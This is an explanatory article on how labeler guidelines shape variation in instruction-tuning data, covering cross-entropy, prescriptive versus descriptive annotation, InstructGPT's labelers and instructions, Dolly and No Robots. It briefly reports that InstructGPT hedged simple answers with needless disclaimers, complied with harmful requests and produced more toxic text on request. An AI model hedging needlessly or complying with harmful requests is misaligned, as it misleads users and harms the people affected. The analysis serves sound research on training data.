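# Labeler guidelines and response variation in instruction data

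## Instruction data, labeler guidelines and response variation

After its first round of training, on a very large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. This makes it a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Developers therefore train it again on *instruction data*, a set of prompts, each paired with one or more answers of the kind an assistant should give. This training is called *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT. An answer that a person writes for the model to imitate is a *demonstration*. The people who write or judge answers, whether paid or volunteer, are *labelers*, though much of the literature calls them "annotators".

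Labelers differ in how they write. One uses a numbered list, another writes two plain sentences, and a third asks the user a question first. So developers also write *labeler guidelines*, which define a good answer through rules, examples and rulings on hard cases. The part covering tone, register, length and format amounts to a *house style*, meant to make answers from dozens of writers read like one person's. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, became the model for many later datasets of this kind.

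According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in instruction data, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Human-written datasets are still the best place to study what guidelines do, because people produce both the rules and the variation those rules act on.

### From a prompt to a stored answer

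A demonstration begins with a prompt written by a real user or a labeler. A labeler reads it with the guidelines at hand and writes an answer. In many projects, a second person then checks the draft and accepts it, edits it or sends it back. The project stores the prompt and the final answer.

*Aya Dataset* (2024) describes an open project to build multilingual instruction data, in which contributors wrote some instruction-response pairs from scratch and reworked others from a pool that included about a million translated pairs. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the year-long project produced 204,000 pairs in 65 languages, with 2,997 participants in 110 countries.

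Most instruction datasets keep only one answer for each prompt, called the *single reference*. This is cheap and suits the training method, but it loses a lot of information. If the reviewer turned a paragraph into a list, the file usually holds only the list. The file also doesn't show what a different labeler would have written for the same prompt, because no other labeler was asked.

For training, software joins each prompt and answer into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers separating the user's part from the assistant's. The textbook's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* notes that the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the same one as in the first round of training. However, developers mask the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count, and the model learns to write like the labelers rather than the users.

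### The cross-entropy loss

For a prompt x and a stored answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the cross-entropy loss is

L(x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the stored answer, after the prompt and the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2, a token that the model rated at one half costs 1 bit, and a token that it rated at one in twenty costs about 4.3 bits. Training adjusts the model so that the total over all the stored answers goes down.

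Now suppose that the labelers, taken together, answer prompt x with text y at some frequency q(y | x). The average loss is then the cross-entropy of q and p, and it splits in two, by a standard identity that Lambert also sets out:

H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the entropy of the labelers' answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and it does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labelers' frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. So the best model under this loss reproduces the frequencies in the data exactly. If 30 per cent of the labelers' answers to some kind of question open with an apology, 30 per cent of that model's answers will too.

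Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state this for a group of k experts (here, labelers) who each have an equal chance of receiving any given prompt. The ideal model is their plain average:

p(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

where fᵢ gives the habits of labeler i.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through a single training step in which the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The stored answer uses the third token. The step raises that token's score in proportion to 0.8, the probability it still lacks, and lowers the other three scores in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Every alternative's score falls, whether the token is good or bad, and the most likely alternative's score falls most. If another labeler's answer uses the first token at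 the same point, the next step raises the first token's score and lowers the third's. These changes cancel out when each token's probability matches its share of the data.

This balance needs more than one answer, but a single reference supplies only one. As Li and colleagues point out, training long enough on one prompt with one stored answer drives the probability of that answer towards 1. The mixture survives, to the extent that it does, because many prompts resemble one another. The model is trained on thousands of requests for advice, from many writers, and has to fit all of them. "Fits the data perfectly" therefore means a perfect fit to what these labelers would write over an endless supply of prompts, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume infinite data. Real training falls short of this. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised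 Fine-Tuning*, find that the range of a model's outputs narrows after SFT. They attribute this to neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and to forgetting of earlier knowledge.

A model also reproduces the mix of responses in its training data only when sampled at temperature 1. The sampler draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and the temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities first. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose a model has learned to open with a list 60 per cent of the time and with prose 40 per cent, and the first token determines which. At temperature 1 it keeps the 60–40 split. At 0.5 it opens with a list 69 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 it does so 98 per cent of the time.

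Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts in the training data. They trained a small model on the chess games of players rated no higher than 1000, and at a temperature near zero it played at about 1500, because players rarely make the same blunder and the vote discards the blunders they don't share. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve in this way, which they attribute to less diverse data. Discarding minority choices helps in chess, where some moves are better than others, but in answers to users it removes the good habits of a minority of labelers along with their mistakes.

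### Legitimate variation and error

Suppose a user writes: "My tomato seedlings are tall and thin and keep falling over. What should I do?" Here are four answers.

- They need more light. Put them in your brightest window or a few inches under a lamp.
- A numbered list: more light, a cooler room, and deeper planting when you move them to bigger pots.
- "That usually means too little light. Where are they standing now, and for how many hours a day do they get sun? Then I can tell you whether a lamp is worth buying."
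- Move them somewhere warmer and darker, so that the stems have time to thicken.

The first three responses are all competent. They differ in length, layout and whether they advise at once or ask first, and a reasonable gardener could be glad of any of them. This is *legitimate variation*. The fourth is an error, since poor light makes seedlings stretch and a warm dark spot will make it worse. But its style is much like that of the first, since both are short, direct, plain prose with no list or question. A house style can rule out lists and questions and still allow the bad advice, so guidelines normally have rules about accuracy as well, and reviewers have to check both.

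The loss treats a wrong answer and an unusual good answer in the same way, as text to which the model should give more probability. People therefore have to separate the two before training, which is difficult. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate mistakes from plausible disagreement in a simpler task, where labelers decide whether one sentence follows from another. It collects the labelers' explanations and then has labelers validate them. Even for this task, according to the paper, the field has neither a theory nor a workable procedure for distinguishing the two consistently.

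Part of the difficulty is that labelers disagree for different reasons. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) draws on an older scheme with three sources of disagreement. The task may be unclear, so that without a rule, "Berlin" in "Berlin decided …" could count as a place or as an organisation. The input may be unclear, as with a post containing a reclaimed slur, where whether it is hateful depends on who wrote it. Or the labelers may have different backgrounds and attitudes.

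A guideline can settle the first kind outright with little loss. It cannot supply the facts missing in the second, but it can specify what labelers should do without them, such as ask the user or assume the innocent reading. For the third kind, a guideline requires every labeler to write as if they held the same view, which removes legitimate variation.

### Variation between labelers and within each labeler

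Two files of demonstrations can be equally varied for quite different reasons. In one, every labeler might write lists half the time. In the other, half the labelers might always write lists and the rest never. Information theory gives a way to separate these. Let X be the prompt, Y the answer and A the labeler who wrote it. Then

H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,A) + I(Y;A|X)

The left-hand side is the total variation in answers to a given prompt. H(Y|X,A) is the variation that remains once the labeler is known, which is the variation *within* labelers. The conditional mutual information, I(Y;A|X), is the part explained by the labeler's identity, which is the variation *between* labelers. The left-hand side is also the minimum training loss, the H(q) of the earlier formula averaged over prompts. Guidelines that make answers more alike lower this minimum and so make the data easier to fit.

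These quantities are practically impossible to estimate for whole answers, because there are too many possible texts, but they are easy to estimate for a single feature. Suppose four labelers are equally likely to receive a given prompt, and they open their answers with a list with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A yes-or-no choice with probability p has entropy −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). The average probability is 0.5, so the total entropy is exactly 1 bit when the labeler is unknown. The entropy is 0.469 bits for each of the labelers at 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.881 bits for each of those at 0.7 and 0.3, so the average within labelers is about 0.675 bits. The remaining 0.325 bits come from differences between labelers.

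Now the developer adds a rule, "avoid opening with a list", and every labeler's probability of opening with a list drops to 0.05. The total entropy falls to about 0.29 bits, all of it from variation within labelers.

| Chance of opening with a list | Total (bits) | Within labelers | Between labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| 0.05 for all four | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
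| 0.5 for all four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The differences between labelers are gone, as the developer wanted, but they account for less than half of the drop in the total. The rest, about 0.39 bits, was variety within individual labelers' own writing, which presumably included some good sense about when a list is useful. The last row of the table shows that differences between labelers can disappear without lowering the total. All four labelers in that row write lists half the time, so their habits are identical, and the total is unchanged.

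A rule such as "Use a list when the user asks for steps, and prose otherwise" is better than either. It also removes nearly all the variation for any given prompt, but it keeps both lists and prose in the dataset, in the places where someone thought they belonged. How much variety a guideline removes depends a lot on whether it bans a form or specifies when to use it.

Between-labeler variation shows up in real datasets. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences, and trained a model to guess the writer from the text. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. On MNLI, a much larger set with 380 writers, it stayed below 0.5. In a separate test, a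 model that received the writer's identity as an extra input did better on all three tasks, for instance 56.4 against 52.2 per cent on OpenBookQA. Some of this may reflect subject matter rather than style, because the writers did not all work from the same material. But people who leave such traces in a one-line question probably also leave them in a three-paragraph answer.

A model trained on the four labelers' demonstrations learns their average, because nothing in the training sequence records who wrote it. At temperature 1 it opens half its answers with a list, which none of the four labelers does. An ideal model would still keep a little of the structure within each answer. Once a list has appeared, the probability that the model should imitate the labeler who opens with a list 90 per cent of the time rises from 25 to 45 per cent (0.9 out of a total of 2.0), and the rest of the answer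 should lean toward that labeler's style. In the next conversation the probability is back at 25 per cent, and a user has no direct way to ask for the second labeler's style. The variety remains only as randomness from one answer to the next, which is much less useful than a choice between known alternatives.

The same formula applies when a single stronger model writes all the demonstrations. A then has only one value, so the variation between labelers is zero even without guidelines.

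### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether a developer should aim for no variation between labelers depends on what the data is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) gave the two options their usual names. In *prescriptive* annotation, all labelers apply a single view set out in the guidelines. In *descriptive* annotation, labelers give their own views and the developer records the differences, much as in a survey.

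In prescriptive work, disagreement between labelers is an error to trace, either to a labeler who misapplied the guidelines or to a gap in the guidelines. In descriptive work, it may be what the project set out to collect, or it may be carelessness, and it is hard to tell which without a right answer to compare against. Röttger and colleagues do not rank the two approaches. A company that must enforce a content policy needs prescriptive data (they mention the 300 pages of rules for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021), and a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive data. They criticize datasets built without choosing either approach, because these record neither one consistent view nor an interpretable spread of views. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) still offers designers much the same choice, between tightening the definitions and adding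 tie-breakers or keeping several labels.

Demonstrations written under a house style are prescriptive annotation in this sense, at least for what the style covers. Keeping only one answer per prompt has a similar effect, because the dataset can't record that two labelers would have answered differently.

Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment with 60 labelers in the UK, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They randomly assigned the labelers to three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

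- The descriptive group read the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", with a request for their own opinion.
- The prescriptive group read "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a request to set their feelings aside and a link to detailed guidelines.
- The control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition of hate speech, and no further guidelines.

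| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ corrects for the agreement expected by chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A κ of 0.20 at 74 per cent agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 67 per cent agreement, presumably because most labels fell on one side.

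The control group had a brief definition and a question that sounded objective, but its members agreed no more than the descriptive group, whose members gave their personal opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on, which suggests that the control group fell back on their own views. The brief definition therefore had almost no effect on agreement, and the detailed guidelines accounted for nearly all of the prescriptive group's higher agreement. The comparison is slightly flawed because, in the prompts as the paper prints them, the prescriptive group is explicitly asked for objective judgements and the control group is not, but that one sentence seems unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

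A second, more serious limit is that the researchers picked only posts on which three earlier labelers had split two to one, in order to provoke disagreement. On ordinary posts, many of them clear-cut, people would agree more even without guidelines, so guidelines would raise agreement less. High agreement also shows only that people applied the same view, not that the view was a good one.

Much of this probably carries over to demonstrations for features that a rule names and a reviewer can check. "Opens with a list" is in effect a yes-or-no label that writers apply to their own answers, and there is no obvious reason why detailed rules would work for other labels but not for this one. But a written answer also involves hundreds of choices that no guideline mentions, such as which example to give, what to leave out and where to stop. Two labelers can follow the same style guide exactly and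 still write answers with hardly a sentence in common. No equivalent of κ measures this variation, and when a prompt has only one reference answer, there is no second answer to compare it with.

The nearest evidence on written text comes from *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which examined the instructions given to crowdworkers for 14 language-understanding datasets. On average, about 73 per cent of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant word pattern, and about 60 per cent of what crowdworkers then wrote used the same pattern. In one part of a dataset about time, every example in the instructions used "how long", as did 88 per cent of the collected questions, although "for how much time" or "what is the duration of" would also have worked. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing examples,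 the dominant patterns became much rarer.

Most of this was question writing, and the patterns were two to four words long, so it is quite different from writing a full answer in a house style. But it suggests that the label experiment, if anything, understates one effect of guidelines. These writers copied "how long" from the examples without any rule telling them to use it, and the people who chose the examples may never have noticed that they were setting a style.

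## InstructGPT: labelers writing on behalf of OpenAI's researchers

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained on a broad range of internet text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three further stages of training. First, labelers wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, labelers ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two outputs a labeler would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its outputs would score highly with the reward model.

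OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the writing and ranking, through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. When a prompt came from a customer, the labeler had to guess from the text alone what the customer wanted, then answer in a way OpenAI's researchers would approve of. The researchers shaped those answers at several points, starting before the labelers wrote any demonstrations.

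### Screening

Candidates took a test in four parts.

- They marked prompts and outputs as sensitive or not, where "sensitive" covered anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text. The researchers had labeled the same items and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- They ranked several outputs for each of a set of customer prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
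- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed a careful response. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team that covered many areas.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of about 75 per cent agreement on the marking and the ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The final choice was subjective.

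A test like this can standardize things that nobody has put into words, because a researcher can give an answer 4 out of 7 without explaining which rule it broke, and a candidate who writes many such answers doesn't join the team. But two of the four parts, plus the self-assessment, dealt with sensitive material, which was rare in the demonstrations. Labelers marked about 0.9 per cent of the demonstration prompts as sensitive, against about 6.9 per cent of the prompts used for ranking (the figures are approximate because labelers did not fill in every field for every prompt). So the screening probably had more effect on how the team judged difficult outputs than on how it answered ordinary questions.

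### Written instructions and a shared chat room

New labelers went through onboarding, and the researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task. When the instructions didn't settle a case, the researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. According to the longer preprint of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, one reason for keeping the team small was that close communication is easier with a few dozen people who do the work full-time.

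The chat room probably mattered a good deal, because researchers could use it to settle cases the written instructions had not anticipated, and one researcher's reply to one labeler could become the practice of all 40. The paper does not reproduce any of these rulings. The instructions also changed during the project, as the researchers amended confusing passages and got a better idea of what they wanted to measure, so two demonstrations written months apart may follow different rules.

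The labelers seem to have found the rules easy to follow. About half the team answered an anonymous survey, and all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly.

### The demonstrations

| Data | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
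| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Across the whole project, as Ouyang and colleagues say, most prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which programmers use its models. But labelers wrote 89 per cent of the prompts for the demonstrations. Customers rarely sent the original GPT-3 the kind of plain instructions an assistant receives, so the researchers needed another source to start from.

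Labelers invented some of their prompts and based others on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. For a third type, a labeler wrote an instruction, such as to judge the sentiment of a tweet, together with several queries and responses. The researchers turned K such pairs into K training examples, each with one response as the demonstration and the other K − 1 pairs in the prompt. Because these examples share an instruction, the set of 12,725 examples contains fewer separate ideas than examples.

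These examples are also a partial exception to the rule that a model has no information about who wrote a demonstration. The same labeler wrote the demonstration and the other pairs in the prompt, so the prompt contains samples of that person's habits. If one labeler answers "Positive" and another "The sentiment is positive", the model can copy the form used in the prompt instead of averaging the two.

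Most demonstrations were very short. Answers to the labelers' own prompts had a median length of 18 tokens, roughly a dozen words, and a quarter had 9 tokens or fewer. Answers to customers' prompts had a median of 39 tokens. A dozen words leave little room for tone or layout, and many of these short answers were presumably labels, names or single facts.

The counts of prompts and demonstrations are identical, so the researchers kept only one demonstration for each prompt. They trained their standard fine-tuned models for 16 *epochs*, or passes through the data. The models were already overfitting after the first epoch, meaning that further training made them worse at predicting the answers people had written to prompts held back from training. The researchers kept training because later versions got better ratings from the reward model and from human raters.

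These results are compatible because the loss and the ratings measure different things. The loss is low only if the model gives reasonable probability to whatever a labeler might write. A rater sees one output and judges whether it is good, so a model that has settled on one good way to answer can get good ratings while its loss gets worse. The researchers chose the final version by its reward-model score, which measures the quality of single answers and doesn't favor a model that gives varied answers.

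The researchers started InstructGPT's reinforcement learning from a separate model that they had trained on the demonstrations for only 2 epochs, not 16, with 10 per cent general text mixed in.

### How far the labelers agreed

Labelers who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time (±1.5 points). The researchers hired a second, held-out group from the same two companies without a screening test. This group produced no training data, and its members agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time (±1.3 points). OpenAI researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

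Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high" for such a complex task. Two people choosing between two outputs at random would agree half the time, so the rates are well above chance but far from full agreement. Suppose all comparisons are equally hard and each labeler picks the more popular output with the same probability p. Two labelers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.726 gives a p of about 0.84, so each labeler would pick the less popular output about one time in six.

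The unscreened labelers agreed with one another more, which is odd. The screening favoured people who ranked outputs as the researchers did, so it should have made the screened labelers more alike. Perhaps the two groups saw outputs of different difficulty, or perhaps the screened labelers had learned to notice finer distinctions and so disagreed more often. The figures give no sign that screening made people's rankings more uniform, and they measure only how people judge answers, not how they write them.

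Another test helps show whether the disagreement came from lasting differences between people. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of labelers in the group left out 69.6 per cent of the time. The small gap suggests that the groups had similar tastes and that most of the disagreement had other causes, such as close calls that the same person might decide differently on another day. But with about eight people in each group, individual tastes would largely average out, so the test could easily miss them.

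The training data contains little trace of this. According to the preprint, most comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor because of the cost.

### What the published instructions fix

An appendix to the paper prints a long excerpt from the labeling instructions that contractors received for final evaluations. The full document appears under that description in OpenAI's *following-instructions-human-feedback*, the public repository that accompanies the paper. People often treat the excerpt as the InstructGPT guidelines, but labelers did not write the demonstrations under these instructions. They put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in the final evaluations, whereas they put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data. The excerpt is still good evidence of what the researchers cared about.

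The excerpt asks labelers to judge whether an output is helpful, truthful and harmless, and gives short examples of each.

- A helpful output uses clear language and answers the question that the user meant to ask. It does not ramble, repeat the question or assume that "football" means American football. If the instruction is too confusing, it asks for clarification.
- A truthful output adds nothing to a summary that was not in the original text. If the user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it corrects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading.
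- A harmless output treats people with respect, gives no bad real-world advice, and contains sexual or violent material only if the user asked for it.

Under the instructions, truthfulness and harmlessness normally matter more than helpfulness. But a labeler may prefer the more helpful output if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes area such as loans, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two outputs are equally helpful but have different faults, the labeler should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an end user, or mark a tie if the task doesn't make clear which one that is. For borderline cases, labelers should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. After that, they should use their "best judgment".

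The rules rank the criteria but leave labelers to judge how far each output meets them. They don't define "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful", so two careful people could apply the exception differently to the same pair of outputs. An agreement rate in the seventies is about what one would expect from such rules. Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech labelers agreed far more under detailed guidelines, but they answered only one yes-or-no question about each post.

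The reversed order matters when, for example, a user asks for an insulting poem about a neighbour. A labeler who puts helpfulness first, as the training rules say to, has good reason to write the poem, but should probably mark it down under the evaluation rules. The researchers confirm in the preprint that they let the model carry out harmful requests, which was before OpenAI had its rules on refusals. They also report that InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when they told both to be as biased as possible.

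InstructGPT did not fully learn the rule about false premises either. In one of the paper's examples, its reply to a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating is that there is no clear answer but there are many theories. The evaluation instructions reject this kind of reply nearly word for word. The researchers suspect that the training set had too few prompts with false premises, which matters because a guideline can only shape demonstrations for situations that come up in the prompts.

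### What writers take from worked examples

The excerpt explains many of its rules through small examples, as most labeling instructions do. Such examples can strongly affect writers, as Parmar and colleagues showed in an experiment that removed them. Ten graduate students in language processing wrote five questions for each of two tasks, one about how long events last and one about what a word in a passage refers to. They used the instructions given to the original crowdworkers, with or without the examples.

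| Task | Dominant pattern, no examples | Dominant pattern, with examples | Distinct patterns, no examples | Distinct patterns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of events ("how long") | 38% | 68% | 10 | 4 |
| Reference of words ("What is the name") | 8% | 32% | 9 | 5 |

The experiment is tiny, and "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so it made up over a third of the questions even without examples. Still, the effect is large and appears in both tasks, and the participants were students in the field, who presumably knew more than most crowdworkers about the dangers of repetitive data.

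A longer list of examples does not necessarily help either. In the instructions for Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36 per cent of the 11 sample questions followed the "What is the name" pattern, and crowdworkers used it in nearly 60 per cent of theirs. Crowdworkers amplified the dominant pattern in five of the 14 datasets, all of which had relatively many examples. Writers seem to copy whatever the examples have in common, so a longer list helps only if the added examples differ from the rest.

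The copying also affected models. Parmar and colleagues trained models on questions that followed the dominant pattern and tested them on questions with and without it. The smaller models had an average F1 score of 55.9 out of 100 on questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it, while the larger models dropped only from 54.5 to 50.0. When the training data included both kinds of question, the gap shrank to about 4 points for the smaller models and 1.4 points for the larger ones.

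That is fairly reassuring about accuracy, since even the larger models were tiny by present standards. The reassurance doesn't extend to demonstrations, because the copied pattern is part of the answer and the loss trains the model directly to produce it. A bigger model will learn the pattern at least as well. The researchers' suggested remedy would work for demonstrations too. A project can keep a growing pool of varied examples and show each labeler a different random selection, so that no single phrasing is shown to everyone.

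### Whether this was a house style

The published instructions contain little guidance on style beyond using clear language and avoiding rambling and repetition. They have no rules about greetings, contractions, the use of "I", lists, headings or the number of sentences. In the evaluations, labelers recorded 12 things about each output, including its overall quality, made-up facts, harmful advice and moral judgements. None of these concerned layout, and the closest to tone was whether the output would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

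A single voice would also have made many answers wrong. About a quarter of the demonstration prompts contained an explicit constraint on the answer, not counting safety constraints, and 18 per cent were requests to continue a text. The researchers' sample prompts, which imitate real customer requests, include some in which the user sets the voice, such as a sarcastic chatbot that answers reluctantly, a conversation with an enlightened Buddha, rap lyrics based on a news article and a summary for a second grader.

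The best argument that the labelers wrote alike is the comparison to a customer assistant. Most people have a fairly definite idea of how a customer assistant talks: politely, calmly and without strong opinions. The comparison could therefore standardize a lot of writing without a page of style rules. The screening and the chat room could also have made the writing more uniform. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's language suited a customer assistant better than GPT-3's. But they give no measure of how similarly the 40 labelers wrote, and a model can become more polite without the labelers writing more alike.

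The paper does trace one habit of InstructGPT's style, excessive hedging, to an instruction. The model sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it began with a disclaimer that nobody could accurately predict the result. According to the preprint, the researchers had instructed labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about what one doesn't know. They suspect that labelers therefore ranked hedged outputs higher and that the reward model learned this preference. The published excerpt doesn't include this instruction.

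The researchers meant this as a rule about honesty, but it became a style of phrasing. Labelers also applied it when ranking outputs, so it would have affected the model even if no labeler had written a hedged demonstration. This evidence suggests that the InstructGPT guidelines imposed a policy and that any common voice the model had was partly a by-product, so the guidelines are a weak example of a deliberate house style.

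### Whose preferences the model learned

The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by extension to those of OpenAI. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases. They add that labelers' preferences depend on the instructions, on being paid for the work and on who is paying. They also call for more study of how different instructions change the data, which they did not test.

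In a survey of 19 labelers, 22 per cent of those who gave a nationality were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, with one person each from seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35. Half were men and 44 per cent women, and nearly 90 per cent had a university degree. Over 96 per cent of the data was in English.

The screening and instructions were largely meant to make a labeler's own outlook matter less, so the model's outlook can't be inferred directly from these figures. A Bangladeshi labeler who passed the test had shown that she could judge sensitive text much as a researcher in San Francisco would. In the terms of Röttger and colleagues, this was prescriptive work, although labelers were also asked to use their best judgment, which left some room for personal views. The team's make-up probably mattered most in word choice, choice of examples and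 what seemed polite, which the instructions didn't cover.

Customers also had an influence, because they supplied most of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had picked most of these customers from a waiting list, and the first names on that list came from its employees, so the customers were also closer to OpenAI than the general public was.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so its appeal extended beyond the people who had trained it, although both groups came from the same two companies. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that the InstructGPT models had become the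 default on its API, which meant that the judgements of about 40 contractors and a small research team affected the answers every customer received by default.

### What Dolly and No Robots took over

Later open datasets borrowed little from InstructGPT beyond its list of tasks. In 2023 the data company Databricks invited its employees to write prompts and answers for a dataset called Dolly, and collected more than 15,000 pairs. Seven of Dolly's eight categories came from the InstructGPT paper, including brainstorming, summarization and open question answering, and the eighth was free-form. Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia.

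Databricks kept its guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, and warned that contributors might have followed them less strictly as a result. Contributors got a brief description of each task and some typical prompts. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive, said that close to 5,000 people in 40 countries contributed. He also pointed out that they worked for a tech company, were mostly men, and included very few doctors or musicians.

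That makes about three records per person, compared with roughly 300 demonstrations per InstructGPT labeler. With so many writers and so few rules, Dolly should contain much more variation between labelers, but also more careless work. Nobody can check this from the published file, because it includes the category, instruction, any reference text and answer, but not who wrote each record. The typical prompts that contributors saw may also have led them to write questions that follow a few patterns, as in the experiment with the graduate students.

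No Robots follows InstructGPT more closely. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 prompts and demonstrations by "skilled human annotators", modelled on OpenAI's instruction dataset. Its task proportions almost exactly match those Ouyang and colleagues published.

| Task | InstructGPT, customer prompts for ranking | No Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 12.4% |
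| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Other (InstructGPT) or coding (No Robots) | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The InstructGPT column describes the prompts for which labelers ranked outputs, not the demonstration prompts, most of which labelers had invented. No Robots therefore contains demonstrations written for the mix of requests that OpenAI's early customers happened to send. The No Robots card has only placeholders for who the annotators were and how they worked. Its sample conversation features a chatbot that stutters and doubts its own answers, and the demonstrations stutter too, so at least in this case the prompt took priority over any house style.

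The influence of the InstructGPT instructions is clearer in preference data. Lambert (2023) acknowledges that he based *Comparison Labeling Instructions* partly on OpenAI's public guidelines. His labelers rate which of two chatbot responses is more helpful on a scale from 1 to 8, where "helpful" means whatever they personally find more useful. His instructions omit truthfulness and harmlessness as separate criteria, along with the rules for weighing them. OpenAI's labelers decided borderline cases by which response they would rather receive, and Lambert's use a similar test for every case. This moved the instructions most of the way from prescriptive to descriptive annotation, since labelers no longer had to judge on anyone else's behalf.

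## Anthropic and OpenAssistant: two datasets that kept more of the disagreement

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers. Anthropic trained a similar assistant at about the same time but did not filter its crowdworkers this way. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", because they wanted to evaluate training techniques, not to define the terms. A year later, volunteers for the open project OpenAssistant wrote more than one reply to the same prompt, whereas most instruction datasets have only one. Both projects still had guidelines, and both lost some of the variety they had collected.

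### Anthropic's comparisons

Crowdworkers held text conversations with a language model. At each of its turns, the model offered two responses, and the worker picked one to continue with. Some workers asked for help with any task that involved text, and picked the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

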